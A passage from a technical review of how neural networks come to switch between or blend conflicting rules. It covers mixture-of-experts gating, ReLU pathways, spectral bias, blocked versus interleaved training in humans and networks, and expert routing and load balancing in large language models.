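The errors differ in how complete a split they require. The random-pick and likelihood errors are zero only at g = w = 1, where the division is complete. The blended error is zero whenever gw = 1. With w = 3 and g = 1/3, for instance, the right expert outputs 3x with proportion 2/3, the wrong one outputs −3x with proportion 1/3, and the weighted sum is exactly x. If the experts' weights and the gate's scores all start near zero and learn at the same rate, gradient descent on the blended error stops at w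 ≈ 1.27, with proportions of about 89% and 11%. The output then switches perfectly between contexts, although the experts still partly cancel each other.

So a network trained on the blended error can still learn to switch, but it has no pressure to finish dividing the inputs between its experts. In *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Rastegar (2026) also found that a small contrast between the experts makes a balanced gate unstable in a simplified two-expert calculation with blended squared error. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) used a blended error to train two linear experts on a target that jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0. The network still used both experts and put the gate's boundary near the jump.

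Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied the blended error when all the experts share one target and can change their outputs freely. They proved that the gate's proportions settle strictly between 0 and 1, so it never drops an expert completely. The gate settles because the residual that would push it further disappears as the experts learn. If the experts learn slowly, though, the gate can keep almost all its weight on one expert for a long time before it settles.

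Incomplete division also makes the individual experts hard to interpret. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) points out that when experts give similar predictions on inputs they share, changes in the experts and in their weights can partly cancel. A mixture can therefore predict accurately even if its experts haven't learned the separate rules that generated the data.

Reinforcement can also make the gate favor one expert instead of dividing the cases usefully. Kiselev's simplest model has two experts whose scores rise each time the gate selects them, whether or not they did well, and otherwise decay. With reinforcement of strength a and decay at rate γ, balanced use is stable only up to a = 2γ. At a = 3 and γ = 1, one expert ends up handling about 93% of the cases, and a small initial asymmetry determines which one.

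### When a division is possible

Without a cue, a gate cannot tell the contexts apart. If the targets are +1 and −1 equally often, training on either the blended or the random-pick error leads to an output of 0, the average. The likelihood error can keep one expert near each target, with the gate at one half, only if the distance between the targets is more than twice the spread of the bell curves. With a spread of 1, both experts end at 0. With a spread of 0.25, they end almost exactly at +1 and −1. Picking one of these two experts at random gives a probability mixture, while averaging their outputs gives a blend.

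Even when a cue is available, a mixture of experts needs enough data to learn to use it. In *Statistical Mechanics of the Mixture of Experts*, Kang and Oh analysed a network with two experts that learns from examples generated by a second network of the same design. Their approximate calculation, at one noise level, gives a critical amount of data of about 51.5 examples per input dimension. Below that amount, the learned gate divides the inputs little better than at random, and each expert resembles both of the second network's experts equally. Just above it, the division begins to improve steeply, and with more data each expert comes to match one of the second network's experts. In a two-level version with four experts, the experts first separate into two groups, and it takes more data for the experts within each group to separate.

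Using more experts than the data require also helps. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) studied data that fall into m clusters, each with its own linear rule. They proved that gradient training on the likelihood succeeds with a number of experts proportional to m log m, if the clusters are far enough apart and similar in size, after an initial fit to nearby data puts each expert close to its cluster's true rule. The gate's starting positions are drawn at random, and this many draws make it likely that every cluster gets one. In experiments, training often failed when there were only as many experts as clusters.

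The surplus experts then go mostly unused, as they did in the vowel experiment. With 16 experts and clusters of equal size, the effective number in use was 6.09, against an ideal of 6. With unequal clusters, it was 3.82, against an ideal of 3.79. A penalty that encouraged equal use of the experts raised these numbers, but at higher strengths it cut the success rate from 100% and 85% to between 25% and 45%. Large language models are often trained with such penalties for practical reasons, so equal use of experts is poor evidence of a good division.

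### The gate's input shapes the division

Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, extended the vowel task to ten vowels. When the gate and the experts both received only the formants, the system grouped vowels by tongue position, and a single expert always handled the four front vowels. When the experts received the formants but the gate received the speaker's identity, the system grouped speakers, even though the gate's input did not label them as men, women or children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men, another handled 87% of the children, and a third handled 43% of the women and almost no one else.

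By the end of training, the gate nearly always gave one expert a proportion close to 1. On this harder task, with formants alone, the mixtures misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, while ordinary networks misclassified 23.3%. Some of the mixtures started with far more weights than the ordinary networks, but Nowlan and Hinton had sized the ordinary networks by trying different numbers of hidden units until performance nearly stopped improving.

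The speed advantage is less certain. A 2026 reimplementation, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, trained four linear experts on the original four-vowel task. Over five runs, the mixture took 22.2 passes to reach 90% accuracy, while an ordinary network of the same size took 12.2. The mixture's final accuracy was slightly higher, at 92.8% against 90.1%. The reimplementation attributes its slower mixture to simpler input, claiming that the original had about 100 input numbers and larger experts. But the 1991 experiment also used two formants and linear experts, so this cannot be the reason. The difference may arise because the new version updated the weights after every 32 examples instead of once per pass, used the likelihood error for categories, and measured the time to reach a set accuracy instead of a set squared error.

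The division did reappear, with the gate again using only two of the four experts, one for the front vowels and one for the back vowels. There is therefore stronger evidence for the tendency to divide the cases than for the claim that dividing them speeds up learning. But all of these systems are tiny and have a gate that their designers built in, so they do not show whether an ordinary network would form one.

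A gate also doesn't always divide inputs among experts as a person would. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained experts to reconstruct images and found that the experts divided the images by visual features that cut across human categories. For example, one expert specialised in faces and cats. Such a division may work well for reconstruction, but some other divisions that gates learn are poor.

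Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, trained a gate and five experts together on images of handwritten digits, measuring the error on the blended output. The gate used only three of the experts. When they trained six experts on a mix of digits and pictures of clothes, one expert handled some of both. To test whether these divisions were good, they trained other gates on hand-chosen divisions, such as two digits per expert, then froze each gate and trained new experts behind it. The hand-chosen divisions cut the error rate on new images from 12% to 8% for the digits and from 15% to 10% for the mixed set. During joint training, the gate had developed a poor division early, and further training had reinforced it.

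## How networks without separate experts learn to switch

A network with no built-in gate can still switch, because a rectified linear unit acts as a gate. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, write the unit's output as step(wx) · wx, where wx is the weighted sum of its inputs and the step function is 1 for positive sums and 0 otherwise. The step function turns the linear unit wx on or off.

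The earlier task with targets x in context A and −x in context B shows how a cue can control these gates. The four units in its solution compute x + c, c − x, x − c and −x − c, and output zero if the result is negative. Since x lies between −1 and 1 and the cue c is +1 in context A and −1 in context B, the sign of each sum depends only on the cue. In context A, the first two units are on. They output 1 + x and 1 − x, and half the difference between them is x. In context B, those two are off, and the other two produce −x in the same way. The network therefore contains two linear subnetworks, and the cue determines which one is active.

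### Rich and lazy training

Neuroscientists study a similar problem by showing monkeys coloured, moving dots. A cue indicates whether the monkey should respond to the colour or the motion, which can call for opposite responses. Ostojic and Fusi explain how one layer of rectified units can solve this task. One context turns on a group of units whose weights carry colour to the output, and the other turns on a group that carries motion.

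Gradient descent does not always produce such tidy groups. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Networks that started with large weights learned mainly by adjusting the weights from the hidden units to the output, and their hidden units' initial random responses barely changed. Researchers call this lazy training. Networks that started with small weights reshaped the hidden units' responses to suit the task, which is called rich training. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but the rich ones were more robust to noisy images.

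In the rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context. The two context inputs tended to have weights of opposite sign into these units, so one context pushed a unit above zero and the other pushed it below. Most of the other active units were insensitive to context and followed a single blended rule that depended on both positions. Without a context cue, a network's best output under squared error would be the average of the two positions, which divides the stimuli along a diagonal. The networks relied on the context-specific units to switch between rules. Removing those units cut accuracy to about 70%, roughly what one diagonal boundary would achieve, while removing the units that followed the blended rule did no harm.

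In the lazy networks, removing either group of units had much the same effect, yet these networks also solved the task. Salinas (2004), in *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps*, shows how a network can switch without units that turn fully on and off. In one of his models, the correct eye movement is towards a spot of light in one context and to the mirror-image position in the other, so the targets are again x and −x. He proved that units whose activity only partly depends on context can produce the same average outputs as units that switch completely, provided that units with similar responses to the stimulus differ in how context affects them. The readout then subtracts the activity that belongs to the wrong context, so a network without clear context-specific units may still be switching. However, its output is noisier. When every unit kept about 60% of its activity in its less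 favoured context, eye-movement errors were about twice as large as with complete switching.

### The race between pathways

To work out how such a division forms during training, Saxe and colleagues used a simplified network called a gated deep linear network. They specify in advance which gates are open for each input, and everything else is linear. Each path from an input to an output runs through a series of weights. The path contributes the product of those weights times the input if all its gates are open, and nothing otherwise.

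The gradient for a weight is then a sum over all the paths that run through it. Each path's term depends on the other weights along the path and on the remaining error on the inputs that open the path's gates. These inputs are in effect the path's own training set. Other things being equal, a weight that lies on more paths learns faster because its sum has more terms.

Saxe and colleagues tested the simplification on XOR, a task in which the answer is positive if exactly one of two inputs is on. No linear network can solve XOR, but a gated network can do it with four paths, each open for one of the four possible inputs. The equations describing how this gated network learns closely matched simulations of ordinary rectified networks with 128 hidden units and small initial weights.

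A small example shows why sharing speeds up learning. Let a network output s + a in context A and s + b in context B, so that both contexts use the weight s. The targets are 1 and 0.4, and all three weights start at zero. With squared error, a changes in proportion to A's error, b to B's error, and s to their sum, so the average error shrinks three times as fast as the difference between the errors. By the time the average error has fallen by 95%, the difference has fallen by only 63%, and the outputs are about 0.85 and 0.48. The network has almost learned the right average but has not fully separated the contexts. If the targets are 1 and −1 instead, the errors cancel in the update to s, which stays at zero, and a and b do all the learning.

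Saxe and colleagues call the competition between pathways a neural race. They studied a network that had to connect any of several types of input to any of several types of output. It could have used a separate pathway for each combination, or sent them all through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the shared one learns faster and so comes to dominate. In a test with 1,600 combinations of transformed photographs, networks trained on about 40% of the combinations did almost as well on the rest. This required small initial weights, since networks that started with large ones learned their training combinations but failed on new ones.

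The equations for the race are exact only if the gates are fixed and the weights start aligned with the main patterns in the data. The results for random initial weights and for photographs come from simulations. Saxe and colleagues leave open how a network would find its gates.

### From fixed gates to ordinary networks

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question by looking for a gated linear network that behaves like a given ReLU network throughout training. Such a network always exists, because a researcher can copy the on-off pattern of every unit, but it explains little unless it has only a few pathways.

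Their first example adds a third input to XOR that separates the positive cases from the negative ones by a gap of 2Δ, so a linear rule is enough whenever Δ is above zero. They compared a gated network that uses the gap with one that treats all four cases separately, and the rectified network followed whichever learned faster. The changeover came at Δ = √(2/3) (about 0.82). Below that value, the network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. Differences in learning speed can therefore lead a network to divide up a task that a single rule could solve.

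The main task has three contexts. The input names an object and a context, and the output lists the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. The matching gated network has four pathways. One is always open and learns the average output. The other three are each open in two of the three contexts, and together they learn what the average leaves out. No unit in the rectified network was specific to one context.

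A pathway that is open in two contexts also produces some properties that are wrong for the current context, and the other pathways learn to cancel them. The outputs can therefore switch cleanly even though the contexts share units. With four and five contexts, Jarvis and colleagues again found pathways open in all contexts but one. If the same pattern holds for two contexts, each pathway would be open in just one, like the context-specific units in the blob task.

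Jarvis and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single hidden layer trained on the three-context task, only one gating pattern matches the network's learning, and that this pattern allows the fastest learning of any available to the network. The last step of the proof uses simulation to compare the two remaining candidate patterns. The proof also relies on the structure of this dataset, so it does not show that rectified networks always develop the fastest gating pattern.

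With two hidden layers, the network learned in clear stages. The pathway for the average output formed after about 500 passes through the data, and the context pathways formed only after about 12,000. The first pathway receives the context, but because it is linear and always open, the context can only shift its output by the same amount for every object. This pathway therefore cannot learn which properties a particular object has in a particular context. If training had stopped before the context pathways formed, the network's answers would have been partly blended.

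### Why smooth functions come first

A network can also blend early in training because of spectral bias, the tendency to learn functions that change gradually with the input before functions that change sharply. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten waves. It fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high-frequency waves more, which suggests that the sharp parts of a function depend on more precise weights.

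Cao, Fang and colleagues proved a version of this in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) for networks with far more weights than they need. Learning splits into independent components, each with its own speed, and when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are learned faster. The proof does not cover the rich networks above because it uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training. The experimental evidence is broader, and *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) cites experiments that show the bias with various architectures, loss functions and optimisers. However, rectified units can weaken the bias by putting a kink in the output, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026).

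The difficulty of meeting conflicting objectives depends on how steeply the output must change between inputs. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and have targets of +1 and −1. To meet both targets, the output must change by 2 over that distance, so its slope must be at least 2/d somewhere between them. This is true of any continuous function, however large the network.

Rahaman and colleagues show that the steepest slope of a rectified network cannot exceed the product of its layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so this limit rises gradually. If d is 0.1, the slope has to reach 20 for a full switch. While the slope is limited to 5, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.5, and the best pair under squared error is 0.25 and −0.25. At a slope of 10, the best pair is 0.5 and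 −0.5. The network thus moves from a blend towards a switch as its weights grow, although a network with large weights may still lack a steep slope where it needs one.

By the same argument, a network whose slope never exceeds L needs a transition zone at least 2/L wide to get from −1 to +1. If a later step keeps only the sign of the output, however, outputs of 0.25 and −0.25 are enough for a complete switch.

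A switch is harder to learn when the context cue changes the input only slightly, because the network's output must then change much more steeply. In the blob task, two dedicated inputs signalled the context, as 1 and 0 in one context and 0 and 1 in the other. The input vectors for the same image in the two contexts are therefore √2 apart, so a slope of about 1.4 is enough to move the output between the targets of +1 and −1.

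A good switch's output changes little within each context and sharply between contexts. Trained image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports that changes that improved accuracy on a standard set of small photographs tended to make the learned function vary more sharply overall, but more smoothly near the examples of each class.

### Finding the context without a label

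So far, every network in this section has received the context as part of its input. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network that gets no such cue. It performs one task for a while, then another, then the first again, and nothing marks the changes. Its output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where W₁ and W₂ are two sets of weights, or modules, and c₁ and c₂ are the gates. Gradient descent adjusts the gates as well as the modules, with three constraints. The gates learn faster than the modules, about 43 times faster in the main simulation, and penalties keep them from going negative and hold their total size near 1.

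Recent errors determine which gate is open, whereas in a mixture of experts the gate depends on the input. When the task changes, the active module starts to give wrong answers, and gradient descent closes its gate and opens the other one. The network therefore needs some feedback after each change before it can respond correctly.

Both gates start at one half and both modules start with small random weights, so the network at first relearns each task by changing both modules. Small differences then reinforce each other. If one module suits the current task slightly better, its gate opens further, so it learns more of that task than the other module does. In a simplified version with two tasks, the gap between the gates grows in proportion to how specialised the modules are, and their specialisation grows in proportion to the gap. Similar feedback split the experts of 1991 away from their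 average solution.

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the flexible regime, each module keeps one task and the gates switch between modules. In the forgetful regime, both modules learn the current task and overwrite the previous one. A forgetful network can appear to switch when it is relearning the task each time, but only the flexible network adapted faster and faster over successive changes of task.

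Modules keep more of what they have learned when the gates change quickly. Let r be the time the gates take to change, divided by the time the modules take. For a symmetric pair of fully specialised modules, Sandbrink and colleagues derived an exact formula for how much specialisation survives during a change of task. Halfway through the change, when the gates are equal, specialisation is √(1 − r/2) of its full value. This is 71% if the gates and modules learn equally fast. At the speeds used in the main simulation it is 99%, so the modules hardly change before the gates have switched.

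Long blocks of each task also help, even when total training stays the same. Sandbrink and colleagues show that gating prevents an equally long block of the other task from undoing what the network has learned. Block length probably matters most early in training. A gate's gradient is proportional to the size of its module, so the gates change slowly while the modules are small, and a short block may end before the gates have separated.

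The exact formulas apply to linear networks with two unrelated tasks. In simulations, Sandbrink and colleagues also found gating in an ordinary two-layer linear network with no designated gates, but they still had to make its second layer learn faster and penalise that layer's weights. They then attached their gated layer to an image network that alternated between two ways of labelling handwritten digits. The combined network soon recovered its accuracy after each change, while a network without the gated layer had to relearn each time. They present this experiment as a limited proof of concept.

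### Blocked and interleaved practice

People also seem to benefit from long blocks. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues taught people by trial and error to sort pictures of trees by two rules. People who practised one rule at a time did better on a later test that mixed the rules than people who practised both rules mixed together.

Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent do the reverse. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a small rectified network on two rules of the same kind, with a cue showing which rule applied. When examples of the two rules were mixed at random, the network reached perfect accuracy, with a separate boundary for each rule. When it learned one rule and then the other, it applied the second rule in both contexts, which is neither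 a compromise between the rules nor a switch between them. The cue never changed within a block, so the network could lower its error without using it.

The same researchers reanalysed the human data to see what kind of mistakes people made. One rule for the trees depended on leafiness and the other on the number of branches. After mixed practice, people's choices were closer to a single diagonal boundary that blended the two rules by using both features, whereas after blocked practice they were closer to switching between two separate rules.

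Flesch and colleagues imitated this with two changes to the network. First, they replaced the cue with a running average of recent cues. In mixed training, this average combines the two contexts, so it indicates the current one less reliably. As they gave past cues more weight, the network moved from two boundaries towards one diagonal boundary. Second, after each ordinary update, they strengthened the connections between the cue and the hidden units that were active with it. This gave the two context inputs opposite signs, as in the rich networks, and largely prevented forgetting. With both changes, the network did better after blocked training than after mixed training, as people did. However, it forgot more as the blocks grew longer, while longer blocks helped the network of Sandbrink and colleagues. Both models can produce the human advantage for blocks, but they predict different effects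 when blocks are very long.

The human effect is larger in a task with stories. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024) had people read 200 short stories and predict what would happen next. The place named at the start of each story determined which of two opposite patterns the later events followed, but nobody told the readers this. For the first 160 stories, the pattern changed every 40 stories for one group and every story for the other. The last 40 stories mixed the patterns at random. On these, the first group made 88% of predictions correctly and the second 59% (guessing would give 50%). A replication found 90% and 65%. These figures exclude readers who failed attention checks, but the difference remained when the researchers included everyone. A standard recurrent network again did better when the pattern changed every story.

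Beukers and colleagues attribute the result to surprise. After 40 stories of one pattern, a change causes a large prediction error, which leads people to start a separate mental model for the new pattern. If the patterns alternate from the start, people form no firm expectation, the errors are less distinctive, and people often end up with one model that fits neither pattern well. People who had mixed practice before blocks learned less than people who had the blocks first, which supports this explanation.

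Training in blocks may matter less when the tasks are less alike. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that mixing two tasks hurt performance more when the tasks had similar underlying structures than when they had different ones (*Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*).

### Sudden changes of strategy

A gate that learns gradually can still open suddenly. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 tiny networks a task with coloured, moving dots. At first, only the direction of motion predicted the right answer, but partway through, colour began to predict it too, unannounced. In 49 of the people and 46 of the networks, accuracy on the hardest motion displays then jumped more abruptly than it ever did in control runs where colour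 stayed uninformative. The jump came after an average of 130 trials in people and 175 in networks. This is a single change of strategy during learning, not a switch back and forth between contexts, but it shows how a gate can hide what a network has learned.

Each network multiplied its colour input by a weight and then by a gate. Training added random noise to every update and penalised the absolute size of the gates. The penalty pushes a gate towards zero with a constant force, so the gate can open only if the benefit of using colour exceeds that force. With Löwe and colleagues' settings, a typical colour signal and an output error of 1, the colour weight must exceed about 0.32 for this to happen, and it started at 0.01. While the gate is almost closed, the weight has little effect on the output and receives little gradient, so it changes mostly through noise. Once the weight is large enough,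 the gate starts to open. This strengthens the weight's gradient, which in turn opens the gate further.

Löwe and colleagues call what builds up while the gate is closed "silent knowledge". In the networks that later jumped, the gradients on the colour gate were larger within five trials of colour becoming informative, well before behaviour changed. Networks with no penalty on the gates did not show the same delayed, selective jumps, and neither did networks with a squared penalty, whose force fades as a gate approaches zero. In a larger version with 48 hidden units, only 18% of the networks jumped. The same training can therefore leave some networks using a new cue and others ignoring it, and a test of behaviour shortly before the jump may not show which networks will start using it.

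## What routers in large language models separate

Large language models use mixtures of experts mainly to save computation. A router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to only a few experts, so a model can have many more weights than it uses for any one token. Developers don't usually assign experts to subjects or objectives in advance, so any specialisation comes from training.

### A switch with a blend inside it

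Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A sparse layer replaces that network with several experts and a router. The token arrives as a list of numbers, its hidden state h. The router multiplies h by a matrix to give every expert a score, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and turns those k scores into weights wᵢ with the softmax function. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

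y = Σ wᵢEᵢ(h)

Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before they pick the top k, which changes the weights but not the choice.

With k = 1 the layer only switches between experts, while with a larger k it switches between sets of experts and blends the outputs within each set. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and k = 2. The first expert gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%. If a slight change in the input raises the third score to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second and gets 29%. The layer's output can therefore jump even when the scores change smoothly. Training measures the error of the weighted sum, as the blended error of 1991 did, so the chosen experts can learn to correct one another.

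### Balancing over a few texts or many

A router that keeps choosing the same experts gives them most of the training and leaves the rest undeveloped. It also slows the computation, because developers spread experts across many processors. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. For N experts it is

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of the router's choices that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If one expert takes everything the loss is N, and with perfectly even use it is 1. The shares fᵢ come from yes-or-no choices and provide no gradient, so training works through Pᵢ and pushes hardest against the most-used experts.

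The load-balancing loss can penalise a sensible division of labour between experts, depending on which tokens developers include in the calculation. Take a layer with two experts and k = 1 whose router sends all code to one expert and all poetry to the other, with near certainty. For a batch that is half code and half poetry, the loss is 2(½ · ½ + ½ · ½) = 1, the value for perfect balance. For the code alone it is 2(1 · 1 + 0 · 0) = 2, the worst possible value, and the poetry alone gives the same result.

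*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open-source training software split each batch among processors, calculated the loss on each processor's share and averaged the results. A share often held only a few sequences (continuous stretches of text), commonly from one domain. The researchers instead pooled the counts fᵢ across processors. In a model with 3.4 billion weights, counting over 512 sequences instead of 4 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.17 to 8.04. In a model with 15 billion weights, counting over 512 sequences instead of 16 lowered it from 5.78 to 5.60. The larger model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 48.1% to 54.3%, but its score on a Chinese-language exam stayed at about 64%.

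The experts also became more specialised. With the narrow calculation, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, but many exceeded 0.20 on mathematics with the wide one. Several kinds of Chinese text shared their most-used experts, few of which were heavily used for code.

Pooling helped because the loss was calculated over more varied text, not because pooling gives a steadier estimate of how often the router uses each expert. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the loss on a random sample from the whole batch that was no bigger than one processor's share, and perplexity was again 8.04. In a longer run, changing to the pooled calculation a tenth of the way through training recovered only about half of the improvement. The router seems to settle early, as the gate did in the digit experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

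According to Qiu and colleagues, the DeepSeek-V3 report also compares two methods of balancing. DeepSeek's main method has no balancing loss and instead adjusts a bias on each expert's score according to how much the router uses that expert over the whole batch. DeepSeek found that a balancing loss calculated over the whole batch gave similar results. In Qiu and colleagues' smaller model, the bias method had a perplexity of 8.52 when use was counted over 4 sequences and 8.08 when it was counted over 512.

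In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) compared four balancing methods on text for which a good division was known. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen to have different scripts. They measured specialisation by the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language, leaving out tokens such as digits and punctuation that occur in all eight. Over 98 configurations, the number of sequences in the balancing calculation made far more difference than the method. With one sequence, weaker balancing made experts more specialised but their use less even. With more sequences, the models could have both more specialised experts and more even use. This benefit disappeared when the researchers capped how many tokens each expert could take from a processor's share and discarded the excess. In models 35 times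 larger, trained on ordinary text, including more sequences in the calculation again improved predictions, most of all on specialised text such as scientific papers.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that load balancing trains the router to ignore what the tokens in a batch have in common. They write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is what all the tokens in the batch share and ξ is what sets one apart. The router's matrix R turns this into scores Rμ + Rξ. Rμ is the same for every token, so an expert that scores high in Rμ gets more than its share of tokens. The balancing loss is lowest when Rμ adds the same amount to every expert's score and so has no effect on which expert is chosen. In a batch of only code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code, so the router learns to ignore the features that could have separated code from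 other text.

The proof covers a simplified loss and small scores, and the researchers trained no models to test it. They found that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, the router suppresses the direction that hidden states share. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without such a loss, shows no sign of this, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### A core of experts for every subject

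Even where experts specialise, the router may give most of its weight to the same few experts on every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for such a group in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 experts per layer, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. They sorted the exam questions of MMLU, a common test of knowledge, into nine domains such as physics and law. For each domain and layer, they listed the k experts with the most routing weight.

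The lists were nearly the same. The number of experts on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 0.78. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 64 experts would have about one in common and score around 0.07.

The core of each layer is called its Standing Committee. To qualify, an expert must be on the list in more than 80% of the domains and have a high average rank that varies little. Committees had between one and five members and held 14% to 70.5% of the routing weight, depending on the model and layer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two experts per layer that process every token, which its designers intended for common knowledge, but committees still formed among its other experts. Routers repeatedly sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members, but spread chemical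 symbols and financial jargon across many different experts.

Blocking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the model's accuracy from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. This shows that the model needs these experts, but not that they are special, because the researchers didn't compare the result with blocking other heavily used experts.

"Standing" may also be too strong a word. The researchers repeated the audit of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees in each of the 14 layers they report, but only 8 of the 28 places on these committees went to experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer. So although the core hardly varied between physics and law questions, it did vary between exam questions and web pages.

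The overlap may also depend on where the audit recorded the routing. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded it only at the last token of each question. If the questions all end with the same wording, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the overlap partly reflects that wording. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts while the model was reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Once the model began to write its answer to the question, it used a mix of experts less like the one for the passage. They think the similarity comes partly from the fixed format in which this model begins its replies, since removing the format reduced the similarity.

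### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue mainly that expert specialisation originates outside the router. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two tokens with nearly equal hidden states get nearly equal scores. Tokens with very different hidden states can also get the same scores, because the matrix reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen. In measurements on five models, tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, and tokens with different hidden states sometimes did.

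A hidden state reflects both the token and its context. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b sent the word "apple" to much the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers. By then attention has mixed in information from the surrounding words, which could include a cue to the objective that applies. The router can send two contexts to different experts only if the earlier layers have already separated them.

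The features that separate hidden states may not be the ones a person would pick. The researchers took 60 language models' solutions to 30 math competition problems and ran them through three sparse models. For each solution, they listed the experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by different models had about 60% of these experts in common, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Writing style thus affected the routing about as much as the problem did.

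### Many narrow features in one expert

An expert that serves every subject could still have a narrow, well-defined job. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in *RouterInterp* with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, many of which a person can describe. For every expert in one late layer each of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

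An expert's 20 features should all fall into one group if the expert has a single domain, and into about 16.6 groups if the features are a random selection. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so the experts are more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. One expert, for example, responded both to a type of instruction in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. However, a single group is a demanding standard, because a broad field such as medicine could easily spread over several of the 50 groups.

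The researchers give two reasons for such odd combinations. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, so it makes sense to pair C code with spices and to put closely related features in separate experts. And if developers balance the load over a few texts at a time, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

Lasy and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each expert from its features, and had a second model use the description to predict which passages the expert would help process. A perfect score is 1, and answering "yes" every time scores 0.26. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, which leaves much of the routing unexplained. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34.

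These audits appear to contradict reports that experts specialise in particular domains, sometimes in the same model. OLMoE's developers found that different kinds of text used markedly different experts, yet in the committee audit OLMoE had the most stable lists of the three models. However, the developers compared whole bodies of text, while the audit compared exam questions, by default at one token each. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones in five models and found that texts from different collections had less similar hidden states, which would account for the differences the developers saw. Lasy and colleagues add that an expert can be important for Spanish, for example, even if Spanish is only a small part of what it does. Both findings can therefore be right, because a domain can rely on particular experts even if few experts work mainly on one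 domain.

### Do routers separate inputs that interfere?

Jacobs and colleagues wanted separate experts in order to reduce interference. If modern routers served that purpose, they would tend to send two tokens to different experts when the update for one increases the loss on the other.

The router's own gradient contains no such comparison. Let g be the gradient of a token's loss with respect to the layer's output y. With softmax weights over the chosen experts, the gradient for expert i's score is

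wᵢ g · (Eᵢ(h) − y)

Training therefore raises the score if moving the output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss on this token. This gradient doesn't depend on whether the token's update would make the expert worse on other tokens. Interference can still affect the router indirectly, because if other tokens make an expert worse at a task, the router will gradually shift that task to another expert in the top k. But an expert outside the top k produces no output, so this gradient can't show that it would have done better.

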